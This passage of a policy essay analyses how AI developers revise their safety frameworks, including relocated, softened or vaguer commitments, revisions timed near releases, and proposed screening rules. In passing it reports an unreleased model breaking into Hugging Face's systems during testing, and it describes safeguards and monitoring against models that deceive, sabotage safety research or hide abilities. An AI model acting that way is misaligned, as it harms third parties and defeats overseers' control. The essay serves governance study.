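Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for plans to audit the company's security programme and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the work to include independent checks of its threat modelling, audits of a sample of its controls, and periodic, broadly scoped attacks by "industry-renowned" testers. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. According to Zhu, the nearest counterpart is now in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and lists methods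 such as penetration testing and third-party risk assessments.

If Anthropic hired a competent but little-known firm to attack one of its systems each year, that would fall short of the old expectation but could satisfy the new text. The new text is firmer in one respect, however, because it describes testing as something Anthropic already does, while the old expectation was to have plans for it.

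In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic did not connect the missing passage to the compliance document. Zhu found only eight relocations across all the revisions studied, and developers did not clearly announce six of them, so this case can't show how common such moves are.

Anthropic may have deleted the detailed commitment from its policy without moving it anywhere. It published the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, two months before it revised the policy, so the framework may already have contained the shorter, general version. The framework's changelog suggests this, because its later entries mention risk tiers, thresholds and terminology but not the section on security. Outsiders can't confirm it, since Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the portal and the only one available dates from July 2026. The withdrawal may have an ordinary reason, such as the portal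 hosting only current documents.

When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it wrote that California's law ensured transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But a reader without the old text can't check whether the developer's legally required justification covers every change.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep two documents. It wanted the policy to focus on its most important measures against catastrophic risk, and not to grow with every new legal duty. But the division can mislead anyone who reads only one of them. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 had dropped nuclear and radiological risks and cyber operations without explanation. They suggested that Anthropic might now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the compliance framework covers all three, so their absence from the policy doesn't mean Anthropic has stopped assessing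 them.

### From commitment to recommendation

In Version 3.0, Anthropic also moved some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. The policy's main table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what every frontier developer should do. For AI that could help an expert team create new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones. The industry column recommends security roughly at RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had made that level a future requirement for Anthropic itself.

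They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to begin with a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar protections. It now begins with a lower standard and will adopt stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic announced this move. The introduction to version 3.0 explains the two columns and says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.4 keeps the same division. Even so, a screener who searched the new policy for the old safeguards would still find some of them, and would have to notice that "a frontier developer should" had replaced "we will".

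Some of the remaining promises depend on another document. According to a footnote, Anthropic's column summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents, and adds no separate plans. The entry for automated research includes ambitious security projects that also appear in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments", so the words "we will" in the table may bind the company less than they seem to.

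### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical and promised not to deploy one that still rated above medium with its safeguards in place. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI would handle persuasion outside the framework. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it would do so through the Model Spec (which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave), a ban on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

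OpenAI announced the move and told readers where to look. But none of those three places sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model, so the limit on deployment was not carried over. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

OpenAI's reason was that it would now track a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in the announcement or the changelog which of these criteria persuasion fails. It may fail the last one, because influence campaigns usually take time and a company can shut down the accounts behind them.

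The same revision moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "Research Categories" within the framework. OpenAI promised to study these capabilities and develop tests for them, but no longer tied deployment decisions to the results. A test that checked only whether a topic still appeared in the document would have missed this change, although OpenAI disclosed it in the changelog.

OpenAI brought persuasion back into a framework in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation", when it published the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, so it doesn't restore the old limit. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues, perhaps rightly, that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release.

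The new governance framework removed nothing from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. But it relies on Appendix B of the older document for details of who decides on deployments, and it cites that appendix without a version or date. Appendix B lets the board reverse a deployment decision. If OpenAI removed this power, the governance framework would describe weaker oversight even though its own text had not changed.

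The two documents also have different revision procedures. Material updates to the governance framework go to a board committee and into a public changelog, while changes to the Preparedness Framework go through an internal safety group to OpenAI's leadership. The dependence matters in practice because the Preparedness Framework has been rewritten, as Constantin reported.

### How nuclear plants relocate requirements

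American nuclear plants also move requirements between documents, under rules that cover both the move and later edits. The strictest document is the technical specifications, which a plant can't change without a licence amendment. Over the years these specifications filled up with minor requirements. In 1995 the NRC added four criteria to section 50.36 of its regulations to settle which operating limits must stay. A limit must stay if it concerns any of the following:

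- instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor's cooling-system boundary and show it in the control room
- a condition that the safety analysis assumes at the start of an accident that threatens a barrier against radiation
- equipment that the plant mainly relies on to control such an accident
- equipment that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

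A plant may move other limits to documents that it controls itself, as many did with their requirements for instruments that record earthquakes. The NRC reviews the move first because it changes the licence. When plants converted to standardised specifications, the NRC listed in its evaluations the relocated requirements, their new locations and the rule that would govern later changes. The new location was often the safety report or a manual that the report incorporates, so 50.59, the nuclear screening rule, applied from then on.

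The public still loses notice and the chance to request a hearing, which come with a licence amendment but not with a change under 50.59. The NRC accepts this loss for less important requirements, and the criteria limit which ones qualify.

An AI framework could use a similar rule. For example, any commitment that can stop a release would have to stay in the framework, while reporting formats and contact details could move. Tarnfield's threshold, outside reviewer and 20 days of access would all stay. However, the nuclear criteria rely on a detailed safety analysis showing which equipment matters in which accident. AI developers have nothing as complete, so they would have more room to argue that a particular safeguard is a minor detail.

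### Keeping track of a commitment

A commitment register would catch the change in Tarnfield's handbook. Each entry lists a commitment's permanent number, exact wording, current location and history. When Tarnfield moves the 20-working-day commitment to the handbook, it updates the location and keeps the same entry number. The screening test applies to the text at the listed location, so cutting the 20 days to five in the handbook still triggers the test. Tarnfield can retire an entry number only after full review.

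The register need not be long. Zhu traced between 17 and 73 commitments in each earlier version, although other policies would add more. The register's main weakness is that it doesn't protect commitments missing from it, so someone outside the drafting team should check the first edition against the framework line by line.

A simpler design is to treat every move as a removal unless the destination is public and equally controlled, meaning that the same people approve changes, old versions remain available and the same screening test applies. The commitment must also stay as binding as it was and carry the same consequences. The move of Anthropic's security audits would fail because the earlier texts are missing, that of its industry recommendations because they don't bind the company, and that of OpenAI's persuasion category because the limit on deployment disappeared. All three would go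 to full review, where the reviewers might still approve them.

This rule needs no register, so an outsider can apply it, but it sends some harmless reorganisations to review. A developer can avoid such a review by copying a commitment into the second document instead of moving it, but the copies may then diverge. For example, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in its policy on 8 July 2026 but did not update the compliance framework to match until 24 July. Under a sensible rule for duplicates, the more protective wording would have applied during those 16 days.

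Pinning a reference means naming a fixed version, such as "the reviewer handbook, version 2, 3 March 2026". Later editions of the handbook then have no effect on the framework until Tarnfield updates the reference, and the redline will show that edit. OpenAI's changelog linked to the Model Spec of 8 May 2024, so readers can see the exact text, but OpenAI had already published a newer version in February 2025. Pins can go out of date quickly, and a company shouldn't keep following an old instruction with a known fault.

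Nuclear plants can move part of a commitment to another document. Some reactor limits change each time a plant refuels, and since 1988 the NRC has let plants put those numbers in a separate report. The technical specifications still require the plant to stay within the limits, and they name the approved methods for calculating them. The plant sends each new report to the NRC. A developer could likewise update the questions in a biology test while its framework fixed the method for choosing them and the score that stops a release.

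### Commitments that contain secrets

Some security details shouldn't be public. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and a list of the systems a company monitors would help a thief choose another way in. But a developer can usually publish a promise and keep the details secret. For example, it could reveal little by promising that outside experts will attack its systems twice a year and report to the board. It could then withhold the experts' findings, which might reveal a great deal.

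Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". That is a more likely reason for the change to its audit passage than secrecy, which is also a poor explanation here because the company had already published the passage.

If the wording of a commitment is sensitive, the developer can give the full text to an auditor or regulator, who compares each new version with the last, applies the screening test and publishes the result but not the text. Security plans for US nuclear plants work in a similar way. The public can't read them, but a plant needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for any change that makes its plan less effective, and it must report other changes to the commission within two months.

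Anthropic's external review of its risk reports is a partial model for how outsiders could check confidential commitments. Reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive a text with only the redactions needed to meet legal prohibitions or protect the company's legal rights. They then comment publicly on whether the public version's other redactions are justified and whether any of the hidden material bears on their disagreements with the report. Anthropic guarantees such a review only in limited cases.

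A digital fingerprint would let the public check that the depositary holds the right version. The developer joins the secret document *d* to a long random number *r* and publishes

*h* = *H*(*r*, *d*)

where *H* is a standard hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short document and testing the guess against the code. The depositary receives both *r* and *d*, recalculates *h* and confirms that it matches. If the developer later replaces the document, the new text won't match the published code. The fingerprint reveals only that something changed, so the depositary still has to read both versions to find out whether the commitment became weaker.

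## Can the timing of a revision defeat the test?

The timing of a revision can defeat a screening test because the test compares only two texts, without considering which model is about to be released. A developer can change a rule just before a model would breach it, publish a revision while reviewers are busy with a release, or use California's 30-day window to explain a change after it has taken effect.

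Better publicity would help against the last two tactics but not the first. When Tarnfield, the invented developer, raises its threshold just above its new model's score, the model needs no outside review even if everyone notices the change, because it complies with the rule in force.

### Revisions and the releases that followed them

Several revisions came shortly before a release. The Anthropic revision dates in the table come from Anthropic's policy page, and each gap is the time from a revision to the developer's next major release.

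| Revision | Date | Next major release | Gap | Change that could matter for the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 days | Longer interval between tests |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 days | New thresholds for weapons and automated research |
| OpenAI version 2 | 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 1 day | Persuasion no longer limits deployment |
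| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 days | Security standard excludes more insiders |
| OpenAI rewrite (announcement only) | 18 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 16 days | None before the release |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes closest to changing a rule just before a model would breach it. It amended one footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to stop attackers without state backing from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). The standard already excluded insiders compromised by a state, and the amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore no longer covers a sophisticated engineer who has access to the weights and smuggles them out to sell, even if no government is involved.

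In the same version, Anthropic wrote that all its current models needed only the weaker ASL-2 standard. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protections. Anthropic therefore narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before first applying it to a model.

Ordinary preparation for a release would produce the same dates. Staff who certify that a company meets a standard must read it line by line, and may find wording that nobody had tried to apply before. Anthropic had also promised in version 2.1 to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, so it expected to rethink parts of the policy at about this point. Missing the old standard would not necessarily have blocked the release, since the policy allowed interim measures. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's controls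 already met the old footnote on 13 May. If they did, the amendment made no difference to Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.0 followed a different kind of warning. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced its system of thresholds and mandatory safeguards, citing this difficulty as one reason. In the meantime it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although by its own assessment the policy did not yet require one. A company trying to avoid a threshold's requirements would have had little reason to produce that report early.

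### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day after it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and its safety report describes this as the first launch under the new version. But OpenAI had shown o3 publicly in December 2024, so it had developed at least part of the model under the 2023 framework. That framework's limit on persuasion would have applied to o3. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, o1, medium for persuasion, the highest level allowed. Without a rating for o3 under the old method, outsiders can't tell whether the revision removed an obstacle to releasing o3 or only a test that it would have passed.

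Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the time that it would be "troubling" if developers deprioritised risks just as their systems approached them (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). She did not accuse OpenAI of having done this with o3. An unnamed safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that handling persuasion through terms of service was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

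The launch did not keep OpenAI's revision from being noticed. Goldman and Kahn published their article within a day, with comments from eight specialists and critics. One of them, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, had already noticed that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. A revision by a less prominent company, or a change to a single footnote, might not get such quick scrutiny.

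### OpenAI's rewrite in 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In version 2, OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. OpenAI would therefore have to write part of its framework when a model approached the threshold, so an important change close to a release was very likely from the start.

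On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. A second cause of this decision was an incident during testing in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

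OpenAI did not revise the rule before releasing Astra, although anyone who saw only those two dates might suspect that Astra was breaking the rule and that OpenAI was about to relax it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework. The post linked to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of version 2. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) again described the model as Critical.

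OpenAI's practices became stricter during those weeks. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. It extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. The delays and the computing power used for monitoring support that description better than the announcement alone would.

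The rewrite itself seems to have taken longer. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI announced more safeguards, including training without internet access and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

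These practices are stricter, but they don't establish that the replacement framework will contain stricter commitments. A reviewer should first check what happens to the promise to halt development. OpenAI could complete that promise by specifying the missing safeguards and keeping the halt for models that lack them. It could instead replace the halt with a list of safeguards that it may adjust as it goes, which would weaken the policy even if the list were long.

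OpenAI addresses California's law in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, so a change to the Preparedness Framework alone, such as this rewrite, might not trigger the law's 30-day deadline for publishing a justification.

### How often would chance put a revision near a release?

Suppose a developer releases *r* models a year and an observer counts a revision as suspicious if it comes within *w* days before one. If the windows don't overlap, the share of randomly dated revisions that look suspicious is

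*p* = *r* × *w* / 365

With eight releases a year and a 14-day window, *p* = 112/365, or about 31%. If the releases are also scattered at random, some windows overlap and the figure falls to about 27%. At the 31% rate, a developer that made five revisions on random dates would have about an 84% chance of at least one near-miss. One revision a week before a release is therefore almost no evidence that the timing was deliberate.

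A pattern is better evidence, but it takes many revisions to establish one. Out of ten randomly timed revisions, about three would fall inside a window, and six or more would do so about 5% of the time. In the table, three of the four completed revisions came within 14 days of the next release. If *p* is 31%, at least three out of four would do so by chance about 9% of the time. But if only major releases count and there are four a year, *p* falls to 15% and the probability of that result falls to about 1%. So an observer could make the same dates look ordinary or remarkable by changing the definition of a release. The four revisions also aren't a random sample, since two of them attracted attention partly because of their dates.

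Even a very low probability would rule out only coincidence. Revisions and releases share causes: new test results arrive, lawyers and safety staff read the framework closely, and managers set deadlines for both. Ordinary preparation predicts a cluster just as evasion does, so collecting more dates won't separate them. Other evidence could:

- Drafts. If staff proposed the change before they had the model's test results, they were probably not reacting to those results.
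- Results under the old rule. If the model would have passed anyway, the revision did not help it.
- Direction. Ordinary preparation should produce both strengthenings and weakenings near releases, while evasion should produce mostly weakenings of the rules that the next model would struggle to meet.
- Alternatives. A developer that considered delaying the model, and recorded why it changed the rule instead, has left a decision that others can judge.
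- What happened next. A rule that loosens for one release and tightens again soon afterwards needs a good explanation.

The drafts and test results are inside the company, so a reviewer with confidential access could check them quickly, but an outsider might not be able to resolve the question even after collecting many dates. None of this evidence is conclusive alone. For example, a developer could draft a weaker rule early because it expected a future model to break the old one.

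### Timing in company news and bank accounts

Researchers in finance have much more data on whether timing affects scrutiny. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2009) compared share-price reactions to earnings announced on Fridays, when the weekend may distract investors, with reactions on other weekdays. The immediate reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays and the delayed reaction 70% stronger, so investors took in the news eventually, but more slowly. Trading volume was also 8% lower.

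*Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) attributes the weak Friday reaction to the kind of company that announces on Fridays, because those companies get a weaker reaction on other days too. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) provides evidence of more deliberate timing. It found that managers tended to report bad news after trading hours, on busy days and with less advance notice, and that such announcements got less attention.

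The comparison with safety frameworks is loose. Traders react within minutes, while a framework stays online and a reviewer can read it the following week. But a delayed reaction is less useful once the model is released, because customers are already using it and the developer can't recall any weights it has published. The finding about advance notice is the most relevant, since a screening test can require notice but can't control how busy a week is.

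Bank reporting is a closer parallel to changing a rule just before a model would breach it. A bank that reports its debts only on the last day of each quarter can borrow heavily for most of the quarter, repay just before the reporting date, then borrow again, a practice called window dressing. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market*, found that non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one US market for short-term secured loans at each quarter-end.

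The usual remedy is to measure an average over the whole period, so that one good day has little effect on the result. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report* (2018) compared countries with different reporting rules. Among euro-area banks, which reported quarter-end figures, the year-end contraction in these loans grew from more than $35 billion to more than $145 billion after banks began disclosing their leverage ratios in 2015. The swings were less pronounced among British and American banks, which reported averages.

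Averaging works for banks because a bank's debts create risk every day, but a model release is a single event. If Tarnfield suspends outside review for one week, releases a model and then restores the rule, the rule has been in force for 98% of the year. A test that averaged over the year and tolerated a 5% loss would allow the suspension. Tarnfield's model should instead be held to the strictest version of the rule in force during a set period before its release, so that the company gains nothing from a brief suspension.

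### Four designs that limit the choice of date

A test designer can delay when a revision takes effect, keep applying the old rule to the model, examine revisions made near releases more closely, or limit the dates on which rules may change.

| Design | Rule changed just before a breach | Revision buried by a release | Explanation after the change | How a developer might respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
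| Notice period: a weakening takes effect 30 days after publication | Stops late changes | Gives reviewers time | Stops it, if the reasons come with the notice | Publish as soon as early tests look bad |
| Version lock: a model stays under the rules in force when its training began | Stops it for that model | Makes it pointless for that model | Makes it harmless for that model | Start training early, or call a new model an update |
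| Automatic full review near a release | Sends it to review | Sends it to review | No effect unless review comes before the change | Revise just outside the window |
| Fixed amendment dates: weakenings take effect only on 1 March and 1 September | Stops most changes | Lets reviewers plan | No effect on its own | Move the release instead |

**A notice period** needs to be longer than the time between a worrying test result and a release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. It could have changed its rules in between under a 14-day notice period, but not under a 30-day one. If Anthropic had been required to give 30 days' notice of version 2.2 of its policy, the old footnote would have stayed in force until 13 June 2025. Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard, use its interim measures, or wait another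 22 days.

Notice gives outsiders time to object but no power to block a revision. A developer that knows its models well might also foresee a breach months ahead and publish the weaker rule early enough for the notice period to end before the breach. Notice of revisions also doesn't cover exceptions already in the policy. For example, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but its announcement of the rule mentions no waiting period.

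**A version lock** deals with this problem better, because learning the result early doesn't help a developer if the rules were already fixed. Under a lock set at the start of training, o3 would have needed a persuasion rating.

Deciding when training starts is difficult. Developers often build several models on one base and keep training them after release, so a lock tied to the base could keep a model under very old rules, while one tied to the latest round of training would hardly constrain the developer. A reasonable choice is to start the lock at the first training run specific to the model, and to start a new one with any update that makes the model notably more capable. The lock should block looser rules but let stricter ones apply. Otherwise a developer could begin a token training run just before a stricter rule took effect and keep the lenient one.

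**Automatic review near a release** requires no waiting if reviewers are quick, but the window has to be wide to be useful. With eight releases a year, windows covering the 30 days before each would take up about 66% of the year if they didn't overlap, so reviewers would examine most weakenings anyway. Outsiders also rarely know a release date in advance. It is easier to apply the rule to the release, so that a developer may not release a model within 30 days of a weakening unless reviewers have approved the weakening.

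**Fixed amendment dates** are simple to check. But with two dates a year, a developer that finds a badly set threshold must wait three months on average, and up to six, to fix it. It can also schedule a release for the day after an amendment date. Each company should have its own dates, because shared dates would give reviewers all the revisions at once and divide their attention again.

### Why only weakenings should wait

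Suppose Tarnfield discovers that its 200 tasks omit an important step in making a pathogen, and wants to add tests for it. If every revision required 60 days' notice, the company could still release a model under the defective test during those 60 days. Tarnfield could run the new tests voluntarily, but nobody could hold it to the results until the notice period ended.

OpenAI's response to Astra is a real example of an urgent strengthening. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capabilities, it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. If this change had been a framework commitment subject to 60 days' notice, it would have taken effect on 6 October, more than a month after the release.

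US federal agencies must usually publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that relieve a restriction. The delay gives the people who must obey a rule time to prepare, which they don't need when the rule gives them more freedom. In a safety framework, the developer writes the restrictions for itself and other people bear the risk if it loosens them, so the delay should apply to revisions that loosen restrictions rather than those that tighten them.

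Many revisions strengthen some commitments and weaken others. If Tarnfield replaces an easily memorised biology quiz with a better laboratory test, the new test can apply at once while the old one stays in force until the notice period ends. Running both tests for a month costs money, but it avoids an argument over whether the exchange is a net improvement. If the screener can't tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, the change should wait until the notice period ends. Otherwise a developer could skip the delay by calling every change a strengthening.

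### An emergency exception that expires

Sometimes a developer has to loosen a rule immediately. Suppose Tarnfield gives its outside reviewers access through a portal, and on 3 June it discovers that attackers could use the portal to steal the model. It should close the portal that day, even though this breaks its promise of 20 working days' access. If the test required Tarnfield to wait for permission, the model would remain exposed to theft.

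An executive outside the team responsible for the release could suspend that one commitment for 14 days. On the same day, Tarnfield would publish what it had suspended, why, and the expiry date of 17 June. If publishing details of the fault would help attackers, Tarnfield could share those details privately with the reviewers and publish them after the repair. On 17 June the old commitment would return automatically unless a full review had approved a replacement or one extension. Britain has a similar procedure for some urgent regulations. Ministers can bring them into force at once, but the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period, often 28 or 40 days.

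The exception should also bar Tarnfield from releasing any model covered by the access promise while that promise is suspended. Tarnfield can then close the portal without delay, but it can't use the emergency to release a model without the review. Repeated suspensions of the same commitment should count together, since a developer that suspends a rule for two weeks every month has in effect changed the rule.

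## Can a vague baseline hide later weakening?

A vague baseline can hide a later weakening completely if the commitment was vague from the start, because there is no stricter earlier text to compare against. If a developer instead splits a weakening, relabels it, moves it or rushes it out before a release, the older text still contains the stricter requirement, so a careful comparison can find the difference.

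If Tarnfield, the invented developer, promises only to "seek appropriate outside input", it can replace 20 days of outside review with a phone call without revising its policy. A revision weakens a commitment when it allows conduct that the old wording prohibited. Tarnfield's conduct got worse, but the one vague promise allowed it all along, so no revision weakened the commitment.

A developer can also start with a precise commitment and make it vague later. A test can catch this if it counts a loss of precision as a weakening. If Tarnfield replaces "20 working days" with "appropriate access", the new wording binds it only as far as it chooses, because Tarnfield decides what is appropriate. This is true even though Tarnfield might argue that the new wording could require 30 days for a dangerous model. Unless the test also keeps the original text as a fixed baseline, the screener has to object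 before the revision takes effect, because the vague text then becomes the baseline.

### Precise wording that became vague

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) contained several definite terms that were missing from version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), seven months later. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set a numerical limit on dishonesty, which the company replaced with qualitative criteria in the 2026 version.

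| Commitment | Earlier wording | Later wording | A case that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: threshold for speeding up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | AI doubles the 2020–2024 rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for help with cyberattacks | Cuts costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Major attacks become ten times cheaper |
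| Google DeepMind: safety cases after release | "will be updated through red-teaming" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Testers find a way around the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | A new committee with no safety staff takes over |
| xAI: limit on dishonesty | "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | Risks must be "acceptable", with "a margin of security" | A model lies in 60% of the tests |

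In each case, the earlier wording gives a clearer answer than the later one, which leaves the outcome to the company's judgement.

The edit removed both the amount and the years from the research threshold. "Historical rates" could mean 2020 to 2024, or a period that moves forward with the calendar. Suppose progress runs at 1 unit a year through 2024, 1.5 units in 2025 and 2 units in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the 2020–2024 rate, but only 1.7 times the average of the three years before it. If progress stays at 2 units in 2027, the second ratio falls to 1.3. With a moving average, the threshold rises as AI speeds up research. Under Zhu's own rule, dropping an example introduced by "e.g." is not material, but Zhu counted this edit as a weakening. That seems right, since nothing else in the sentence defined "substantially".

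Google DeepMind also changed "Can or has been used" to "Has been used" in the same sentence. A model that clearly could accelerate research now crosses the threshold only after somebody uses it that way. The company's explanation is that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what a model can do.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, said that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. That could mean a focus on the gravest threats rather than more exact wording, but some of the wording did become more exact. The threshold for full automation used to refer to "the AI R&D pipeline" and now refers to the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI. For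 the misuse thresholds, a footnote sets the baseline as a world without generative AI, which prevents the kind of drift that "historical rates" allows.

The change to the councils was also smaller than it looks. Version 2.0 named them only after "such as", so Google DeepMind could already have used other bodies to approve its response plans. The clearer loss is a separate promise that its AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the company carried out the framework. A generic name does let a company reorganise its committees without revising the framework each time. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026, has a new section on governance, with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it names no body and doesn't restore the "2x". Zhu found that developers' accounts failed to identify 78% of governance changes on the strict reading, the highest rate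 of nine categories, but did not test whether the differences between categories were due to chance.

xAI's old limit came from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A second limit required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI planned to add more thresholds, but removed both of these instead.

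Losing the MASK limit may not have made anyone less safe. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK had "almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment. The other limit was more useful because it measured whether the safeguards stopped dangerous answers. The new framework is broader in some ways, since it adds harmful manipulation as a risk and promises a full assessment at least once a year. Much of its language comes from the EU's code of practice, so xAI may have dropped the numerical limits while rewriting the document to fit the code.

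Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed the numbers from their commitments about thresholds. The Korean company Naver used to aim to evaluate its models every quarter, or sooner if a model's performance had grown sixfold. It replaced that trigger with criteria for context, use case and impact, and disclosed the change in a press release.

A screening test can catch most of these edits by sending a revision to full review if it removes a number, a date, a named decision-maker or a closed list, unless the new wording is at least as strict in every case. When applying the case test, the screener should use the least protective reasonable reading of the new text, because the developer will be free to adopt that reading. This rule will sometimes flag a harmless edit. For example, when Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025, it changed "i.e." to "e.g." before a list of ways in which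 a risk can be "net new". That made the list less exact but may also have let more risks qualify.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a dispute arose over OpenAI's framework, although nobody had revised it. According to OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the coding model of that name was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model reached the High level.

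The Midas Project, the non-profit that tracks changes to safety policies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. Gallagher adds that OpenAI said it had no robust way to assess that autonomy.

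OpenAI broke its promise as The Midas Project reads it, but on OpenAI's reading, showing a violation would require showing that the model had an ability nobody could reliably measure. OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. Nothing in the public record shows that the company adopted this reading in order to release the model. But it published the clarification alongside the model and in a different document, so a redline of the framework would have shown no changes.

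The ambiguity also matters legally. California's SB 53 excuses misleading statements about compliance if they were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company can show that more easily if its promise has two plausible meanings. The question came up again in July, when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for large-scale use inside the company.

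### How nuclear plants remove detail

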